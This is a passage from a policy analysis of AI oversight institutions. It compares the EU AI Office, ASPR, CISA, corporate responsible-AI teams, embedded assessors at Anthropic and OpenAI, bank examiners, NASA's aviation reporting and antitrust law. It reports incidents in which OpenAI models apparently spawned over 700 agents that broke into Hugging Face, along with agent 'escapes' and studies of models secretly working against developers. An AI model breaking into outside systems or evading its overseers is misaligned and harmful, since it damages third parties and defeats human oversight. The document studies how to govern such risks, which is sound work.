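The European Commission put its AI Office inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, the department that makes EU digital policy. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) assigned the Office's staff to write guidance, encourage codes of practice, run the secretariat of a board of member states and develop ways to test models. They would also investigate possible breaches of the coming AI Act and support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. The Office therefore has the same conflict as the British ministry between promoting an industry and checking it. The decision provided few new officials, and most of the staff would already be doing the work or would move from elsewhere in the directorate.

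For two years the Office mostly did policy work, and its best-known product was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers' legal obligations began in August 2025, but the Office couldn't enforce them for another year. In the meantime its staff held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which they questioned developers about their safeguards and suggested improvements.

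*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers the office gained on 2 August 2026. Its officials can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint experts to do it, with access to the source code. They can also order a developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, the American testing centre has to ask developers for access.

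The Office has grown from a low base. Around the start of 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, about 30 of them working on implementing the Act, and called for more than 200. By July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in the compliance unit and 38 in the AI safety unit (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*), but fewer than 40 people must supervise every developer whose most capable models are on sale in the EU.

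Finding leaders took longer. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to the Croatian outlet tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, and the director of the whole Office ran it in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse as head, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but none in AI safety. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in 2025, attributes the hiring problems to low pay, a rule that staff must be EU citizens, and a process that takes months, during which some candidates took other jobs.

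The Commission also asked for 38 more posts for enforcement. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes this expansion as already under way, but Soares says it depends on the EU's 2027 budget. If so, the enforcement duty began at least five months before the extra staff could arrive.

The Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It had also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to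 Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It was sensible to start with companies that had avoided informal contact.

The summer's incidents were harder to deal with. Two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that joined in breaking into Hugging Face, according to the Portuguese newspaper ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, told reporters in November that companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that these gave no overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. It also asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*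 (2026).

The Office thus faced the gap between receiving a report and acting on it, despite its real powers. More staff might have helped it connect the reports sooner. But Virkkunen also said that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. In those cases, the information would not have been in the reports, however many officials read them.

The law may be an obstacle too. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*) that the break-in could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against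 both companies in December or January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Critics want the Office to be bigger and tougher. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph reports. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, and that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast-moving events. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, would concentrate the few enforcement staff on the handful of developers with the most capable models. An open letter to EU leaders in November said that the strictest obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that officials need ways to check those declarations. All these critics favoured strict enforcement from the start, and no one has yet audited the enforcement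 work, which began only in August.

### The US health department's preparedness office

Congress created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina exposed confusion about who led the federal medical response. The assistant secretary's office, also called ASPR, was a staff division within the health secretary's office that coordinated the department's larger agencies, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It also ran some operations itself. It paid companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies and managed teams of doctors and nurses whom the government could send to a disaster. In 2018 it took over the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medicines and equipment, from CDC.

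COVID-19 greatly expanded this operational work. Early in 2020, ASPR and other parts of the department brought Americans home from Wuhan and quarantined them at military bases. GAO concluded in 2021 that the agencies had been unclear about who was in charge, and that coordination and safety problems had put evacuees, staff and nearby communities at risk. A shortage of staff is a poor explanation for the confusion, because the pandemic had not yet overwhelmed the agencies and a well-rehearsed office could have managed that number of evacuees.

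A shortage of supplies better explains the next problem. When the virus spread, the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. Congress had never paid for a reserve near that size. In March, the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of the federal response.

The military then supplied much of the capacity that ASPR lacked. In May 2020 the health and defense departments began Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, buy and distribute vaccines. ASPR's staff knew the drug companies and the science, while the Defense Department provided logistics planners and contracting officers who were used to spending billions quickly. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. Much of the credit belongs to scientific luck and earlier research, but the division of labour evidently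 worked well enough not to delay the vaccines. The health department took over the military's role at the end of 2021.

In January 2022 GAO added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its High-Risk List, which names federal programmes with serious weaknesses. GAO reported failings that had lasted more than a decade, including unclear roles, incomplete data and a poor understanding of what partner organisations could do. The listing covers the whole department, not just ASPR.

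That July the health secretary made ASPR an operating division, with the same rank as CDC, and renamed it the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. Officials expected the change to speed up hiring and contracting, which the office had needed more than two years earlier. GAO reviewed the results in *Public Health Preparedness: HHS Emergency Agency Needs to Strengthen Workforce Planning* (2024) and recommended that ASPR identify which areas were critical to its mission and what staff they needed. ASPR had evidently not done this after well over a year as an operating division. In March 2025 the next administration announced a plan to fold ASPR into CDC. It could do so easily because the department, not Congress, had raised ASPR's rank.

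### From NPPD to CISA

The National Protection and Programs Directorate (NPPD) began in 2007 as a headquarters unit of the Department of Homeland Security. It guarded federal buildings, managed a fingerprint database, helped civilian federal agencies protect their computers, and worked with the companies that run power grids, pipelines and other infrastructure. Few security chiefs at those companies would have known from its name that they should contact it about a hacking incident.

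The directorate gained much of its ability to act before its status changed. The department opened a round-the-clock cyber watch centre in 2009, and in 2014 Congress authorised it to issue binding directives requiring civilian agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems. In November 2018 a law turned the directorate into an operational agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The law brought little new money or power, but it gave the agency a clearer mission and let the department move the building guards and the fingerprint database elsewhere.

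CISA issued its first emergency directive two months later, during a government shutdown. Attackers had been altering the records that direct internet traffic to the right computer, and the directive gave agencies ten business days to secure theirs. A new agency starting from nothing could hardly have done this so soon.

CISA went on to do work much like that of a cross-company AI safety office. One of its programmes warns organisations that intruders are in their systems, ideally before the intruders lock files and demand a ransom. CISA says it sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023, though that figure doesn't measure how many recipients acted in time. A law that took effect in 2021 also lets it subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable device, so that it can tell the owner. But CISA missed one of the most serious intrusions of the period. In December 2020 a private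 security company, FireEye, discovered that hackers had entered its network through software from SolarWinds. They had entered several federal agencies the same way.

GAO examined the reorganisation in *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: Actions Needed to Ensure Organizational Changes Result in More Effective Cybersecurity for Our Nation* (2021). CISA had planned to finish by December 2020, but by mid-February 2021 it had completed 37 of the 94 tasks in the last phase. One overdue task was a memorandum on who does what when the agency manages an incident. Companies that worked with CISA complained that they didn't understand its new structure. Even a sensible reorganisation takes people away from their work, and CISA's was still unfinished more than two years after the law passed, although the agency already had experienced staff.

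CISA then lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 staff during 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and resignations. The Trump administration argued that the agency had strayed from its main job, notably by working on election misinformation. In March 2025 the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies a legal setting for discussing threats privately with officials. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rules for compulsory cyber incident reports, which Congress had required in 2022. The cuts can't be the only reason for the delay, because companies had been objecting to the draft rules since 2024.

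By June 2026 CISA was preparing to hire again, but its head of infrastructure security was leaving for the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency*). The 2018 law has made the agency hard to abolish without an act of Congress, but it didn't protect the staff or their contacts with companies, and a cyber analyst with ten years of those contacts is hard to rehire.

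### Responsible-AI teams inside companies

Many technology companies set up responsible-AI or AI ethics teams in the late 2010s. The teams wrote principles, studied bias and advised colleagues. Companies then began to expect them to change products, for instance by testing before launch whether a face-recognition system worked worse for darker-skinned people and getting someone to fix it if it did. But they often gave the teams no authority over those products.

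Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. They found that companies mostly acted after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that nobody was clearly accountable for preventing harm. Many people did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in their performance reviews. The interviewees wanted companies to build reviews for harm into ordinary product development, with measures of success that managers would take as seriously as sales.

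In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) drew similar conclusions from 25 interviews about ethics work in technology companies. The companies' policies had little connection with what product teams did. Product launches took priority over ethical concerns, which were also hard to express in the metrics companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to do their work. People who raised problems put their careers at some risk, especially if they were from marginalised groups.

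Product teams might have ignored these people even if they had been engineers, because technical skill helps someone find a problem but doesn't entitle them to stop a launch. *It's About Power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) is based on a survey of 115 people who worked on software and interviews with 21 about their ethical concerns. Even people who could read the code often felt unable to change a decision, and some feared losing their job or the visa that depended on it.

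The samples are small, and people with grievances may be more willing to be interviewed. None of the three studies measured whether products became safer or examined whether the managers who overruled ethics staff were right. Still, the accounts come from different companies and agree on the main point.

The history of two groups at Microsoft suggests that authority can make a difference. The ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft cut it to seven in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported, though the company said it was still investing heavily in responsible AI. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. After a review under those rules, Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would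 stop offering software that claimed to infer emotions from faces. So a group that wrote policy could change a product when company rules required others to consult it. But one company's history can't establish that the rules saved the office.

A more recent example is the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which has overseen the military's use of AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) describes a GAO audit, which found that the division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and that 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy were still incomplete in April. Officials were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the parent office was reorganising. The division's council of representatives from across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, which officials blamed on other priorities.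 In the meantime, four parts of the department had trouble putting the policy into practice and could have used the council's help. The council is meeting again but still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

### Comparing the explanations

Four common explanations for these troubles are that the unit lacked authority, that it lacked staff, that it had the wrong skills, and that its duty began before it had the means to carry it out. These explanations fit some cases better than others.

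| Explanation | EU AI Office | ASPR | CISA | Responsible-AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | Weak, except for the dispute over testing before release | Partial; it had a legal role, but agencies disagreed about who led | Weak for federal agencies, stronger for private companies | Strong |
| Missing staff | Strong | Strong once the virus spread | Weak in 2018, stronger after the cuts of 2025 | Partial; strong at the Pentagon |
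| Unsuitable skills | Partial; it has engineers, but it filled senior posts late | Partial; it borrowed logistics and contracting skills | Weak | Weak; engineers met the same resistance |
| Duty before the means | Strong; the new posts await the 2027 budget | Strong | Weak at first, because operations came before the new status | Strong |

Missing authority explains the company teams best, but it can't explain everything. The EU AI Office can order a model off the market, but it still had to ask how many incidents there had been. ASPR's legal role did not settle who was in charge of the evacuees from Wuhan. Authority seems necessary for changing what a company does, but much less helpful for finding out what is happening.

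Staff numbers matter most when the volume of work rises suddenly. But agencies like to blame poor performance on a shortage of staff above all else, because that explanation leads to a larger budget, so it deserves some suspicion. CISA had thousands of employees when it fell behind on its reorganisation.

Skills are the weakest of the four as a separate cause, mainly because a unit can borrow skilled people, as ASPR did on an enormous scale. But borrowing works only if the lender has people to spare when they are needed. The Defense Department had plenty of logistics officers in 2020, but when an AI office needs experts on a misbehaving model, all of them may work for the company that made it.

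The timing explanation fits three of the four cases well, and the exception, CISA, had the smoothest start. This looks like good evidence that a unit should get its staff, authority and skills before its duties. But the timing explanation overlaps with the others, because a unit given a duty too early necessarily lacks at least one of these. Timing explains something more only if the trouble passes once the unit gets what it lacked. At ASPR it didn't pass quickly, since the auditors were still asking for basic workforce planning in 2024. The EU AI Office will be a better test if its 38 posts are funded, because its staff would grow by about a quarter while its legal powers are likely to stay much the same.

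Imposing a duty early can also help politically, because a legislature may refuse to pay for investigators who have nothing to investigate. The approaching date of August 2026 probably helped the AI Office grow from about 85 people to 145. Waiting until a unit is fully ready could take years. As a compromise, the law could start the unit with duties it can already perform, such as receiving reports and asking questions, and set dates and budgets for the rest.

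### What policy staff are good at

Policy people still have a place in operations. They know the law and whom to call, and an office made up only of engineers could fail for lack of either kind of knowledge.

The AI Office's year of dialogues is an example. By August 2026 its officials had questioned many developers about their safeguards and could tell which companies had avoided them. New investigators would have had to start by making contact with the companies. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, which opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect. That team was larger, and it also had people with years of experience in competition law. Such experience matters because a fine on a company as rich as Google will end up in court, where a good technical finding is useless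 if officials broke a procedural rule to get it.

Relationships matter even more where the office has no power to compel anyone. Private companies own most American infrastructure, and CISA usually can't order them to do anything, so the effect of its warnings depends on whether the recipient trusts the caller. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners from 17 firms. Some lacked formal authority inside their companies but got fairness checks done by attaching them to privacy reviews that product teams already had to complete. This required knowledge of the company's rules and a friendly contact in the privacy department.

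A relationship between two policy officials is of little use in an overnight emergency if neither can read a server log. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to use their powers against it. The Commission still describes dialogue as its first choice, which is reasonable for improving a developer's paperwork but risky when an agent is running out of control on someone else's computers. Policy staff can negotiate the terms in advance, as long as a separate duty team has the authority to act during an incident.

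### Conditions behind the better results

Where results were better, CISA, Operation Warp Speed and Microsoft's rule-writing office already had working staff, money or authority when the demand came, or could get them from a partner within weeks. Others also had reason to respond to them: federal agencies had to obey CISA's directives, manufacturers wanted the vaccine contracts, and Microsoft's product teams had to submit sensitive uses for review. In the worse episodes, people often didn't know who was in charge. GAO found this in the evacuation from Wuhan and in CISA's unfinished memorandum, and Rakova and colleagues heard much the same from company staff.

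Defining roles clearly costs far less than creating new posts, so it is an attractive first step for a cross-company AI safety office. A one-page list of who decides, who may call another developer and who takes over when that person is asleep would have helped in several of these cases. The arrangements would also need to be rehearsed, because ASPR's parent department had plans for bringing citizens home and its agencies still got in each other's way.

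Four cases support only a weak inference. All of them attracted attention through a crisis, a scandal or an audit, so quiet successes are probably missing. Auditors look for faults and find some in nearly every agency. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. CISA had the best preparation, but it also had years of practice, a relatively mature field of cybersecurity and bipartisan support in 2018, and any of these could account for its smoother start. ASPR faced the worst pandemic in a century, and even a perfect office might have failed under those conditions.

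Changes within a single body are more informative, because the law governing it and the work it does stay roughly the same. If CISA published monthly figures for its warnings, they could be compared before and after it lost a third of its staff, and again before and after its new hiring.

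## Powers and limits

A clear list of who decides and who calls whom won't help much if a company can refuse to show the office a log or can stop it from warning anyone. A cross-company office may hold five powers: to see information, to require an answer, to delay or stop a release, to warn other companies, and to publish. The source of each power matters, because whoever grants a power can usually take it back.

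| Power | Who can grant it | Who can override it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See information | Management or the board for an inside office; a contract or a law for an outside one | Managers who narrow the access; courts, if a law grants it | The office knows only what the company chooses to tell it |
| Require an answer | The board; a law; a contract, more weakly | Executives, unless the board backs the office; courts | Nobody explains a worrying log until the danger has passed |
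| Delay or stop a release | The chief executive or the board; a law | The same chief executive or board; courts | A model can go on sale while staff are still checking a warning |
| Warn other companies | Management or the board; a sharing agreement; a law | Executives and lawyers; officials who classify the finding | Other developers keep running models with the same fault |
| Publish | The board; a contract; a law | A company with redaction rights; political superiors | Outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on a finding |

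The other powers depend on access to information, and a company can grant access without giving anyone enough time to use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two of them from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

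The office also needs someone to explain the documents it receives, usually the person who ran the test. A board can order its executives to answer an internal office's questions in writing by a deadline. An outside evaluator with a contract can complain or sue, but either takes too long to help during an incident. A law can add a penalty, as the EU's AI Act does for developers that give the Commission incomplete or misleading information.

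The power to stop a release is the hardest to obtain. It can also backfire, because product teams may avoid showing bad results to an office that could block their model indefinitely. A pause of two or three days is easier to defend. It gives other people time to check a finding, and a false alarm delays the developer by only a few days.

By comparison, a company gives up almost nothing by granting the office a power to warn. This power should cover victims outside the industry as well as rival developers, since Hugging Face was not a rival of OpenAI. A power to publish lets outsiders see when someone has overridden the office's other powers. But publishing early can help attackers, so it is reasonable to give a company time to fix a fault first, within a set deadline.

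### The embedded assessors of late 2026

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's at an AI developer. They are the best recent test of these powers because their terms are partly public and two rival companies negotiated them within weeks of each other.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow the pace at which models improve. He also proposed that every frontier developer host a team of outside evaluators, who would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic unilaterally committed to hosting such a team, and Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

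In difficult negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. It announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

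| Assessor and host | Time | Scope | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legal advice or, normally, model architecture | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI chooses which staff may talk, and can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
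| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Mainly records and saved versions of the model from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and documents; OpenAI approves the staff | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
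| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Monitoring training runs and fixing unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", otherwise undefined | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers or actions.)

Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lets its staff talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. If Anthropic removes a passage from a METR report, METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, but may not reveal what the passage contained. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to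 publish.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's, so Transluce is an embedded assessor only in a loose sense. Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings, including those on internal models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

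Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company can limit the power to require an answer. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may prevent Apollo from publishing rumours as fact, but it also gives OpenAI a say over awkward evidence that exists only in someone's memory. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report that it declined. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

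Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI does offer assessors technical material, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. This material may be more useful than Slack for some questions, such as whether a training run rewarded deception.

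The scope of the work is a bigger weakness. METR had asked to study internal incidents and gave Hugging Face as an example, but its first assessment at OpenAI will cover a single training run. California's lawsuit lists about 80 incidents at the company, so there would be plenty to study. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work looks more like a technical service than an outside check. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the offer down.

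In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The November protocols provide for such disclosure periods. Reports on Anthropic's terms mention no similar delay.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, had recommended stronger terms than OpenAI's: continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate disagreements. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to these terms than OpenAI's pilots do, although Transluce's route to a board committee is a good example of escalation.

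The reported terms of both schemes cover publication but not private warnings to another developer, which is a gap for cross-company work. METR works inside both companies, but confidentiality terms bind its team at Anthropic, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. These restrictions protect trade secrets, and Anthropic is unlikely to have opened its systems without them. But if the team found a fault that OpenAI's models might share, it would probably need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone at OpenAI before publishing.

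Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering them all. It could compare the companies, but each company approved what non-public information METR disclosed. A future agreement could keep that approval for published details but let METR send an urgent technical warning without it.

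### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does, and resident examiners are meant to reduce that advantage.

Six assessors at Anthropic will certainly miss things, since a much larger team of bank examiners did. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners with legal powers at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, and they missed trades in the bank's London office that lost more than $6 billion. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs makes a similar point about numbers in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His company sells security services, but that doesn't affect the comparison of staff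 numbers.

A bank's examiners come from an agency that can order it to change its practices, while METR's position depends on an agreement with Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. It also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

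This objection reflects a fear of capture, in which people who are supposed to check a company come to see things its way. Bank supervision provides unusually frank evidence of this. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the Bank's supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim had wide access to staff on the understanding that the results would stay private, though they later became public.

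Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. Some thought they would get more information by being gentle. Examiners were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and a habit of seeking consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and rewarding them for it.

Changing the culture proved hard. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. Recordings she had secretly made came out in 2014. In one, a superior pressed her to soften her conclusion that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without ruling on what had happened. Her experience closely resembles what Beim had described, though one examiner's experience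 proves little about an institution.

The New York Fed already had the legal powers that METR lacks, so granting METR those powers wouldn't be enough to prevent capture. Part of the problem was inside the Fed, where a blunt finding had to go through several managers before it reached the bank being supervised. METR is much smaller, which may help.

METR also has the right to publish its findings, whereas American law keeps most bank examination findings secret. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that rated the danger from automated research as very low, and wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish that. However, the review came before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, and capture usually develops slowly.

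A developer could reduce the risk by rotating assessors every year or two, using more than one organisation, and barring assessors from taking a job at the company for some time afterwards. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A drawback of rotation is that a new assessor needs weeks to learn a company's systems.

### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

Assessors cannot read everything, so they also depend on employees to report problems they notice. American aviation has encouraged such reports since the 1970s by keeping them from the regulator.

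On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had an internal reporting programme and warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn other airlines.

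The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked the space agency, NASA, to receive and analyse the reports. NASA knew aviation but had no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA paid for it.

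NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details from reports and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them, but they can't order anyone to act. The system has received more than two million reports, which are good for discovering hazards but poor for measuring how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report.

People who report to NASA receive two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports as evidence in enforcement, except for reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the fine or suspension for someone who reported the event to NASA within ten days, though it can still put the violation on record. The waiver doesn't apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or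 showed that the person was unfit for the job, or if the FAA found that they had committed another violation in the previous five years.

An AI version of the aviation reporting system would fill a gap in state reporting laws, under which reports can reach the officials who bring lawsuits. Its host would need to have technical staff but no power to fine developers. Copying the aviation rules wouldn't be enough, though, because AI researchers probably fear their employers more than regulators. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. thezvi doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

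Anonymity would also be weaker. Thousands of pilots fly into Dulles, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular failure in an unreleased model, so their managers could guess who reported it. An AI reporting system would therefore need a legal ban on retaliation, and its staff might sometimes have to hold a report until they could combine it with others.

### Antitrust law

A cross-company office passes information between competitors, which can create legal trouble in the United States, where Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without hearing a justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason,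 weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a challenge. He sees little risk when companies test one another's models, share incident reports or build a model together for safety tests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, as OpenAI described that August. The risk grows if the exchange includes an unreleased model, because a competitor could learn about release dates or product plans. An office can limit this risk by sending the fault, the evidence for it and a suggested fix, and leaving out commercial information.

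An agreed pause is legally much riskier, because companies that promise each other to stop developing or releasing models are restricting output. The risk depends on how the pause comes about. Felstead analyzes four versions from *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023).

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
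| Pausing agreement | Companies contract to pause if one of their models fails a danger test | High; a court might apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, and one company's failed test makes the others pause | Uncertain; an independent auditor with objective tests might win a hearing under the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for companies that comply |

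Amodei's proposal to slow the industry down could fall into more than one of these rows. Rivals would be fairly safe if each decided separately to slow down, but not if they signed a common schedule. METR already works with several developers, so it could become something like a mutual auditor if companies promised to act on its results. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, and to help it instead. Felstead thinks keeping this promise could require an unlawful agreement.

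Two older Supreme Court decisions suggest caution about agreements between developers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that informal approval by federal officials didn't excuse oil companies for jointly propping up prices. The White House's request that developers agree on standards among themselves may therefore give them little protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. A developer defending a pause would have to explain why its case was different.

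State attorneys general and private companies can also sue, whatever the justice department's attitude. A start-up that lost business during an agreed pause could seek three times its losses. Even a weak case might deter companies from cooperating, because defending against it is slow and expensive.

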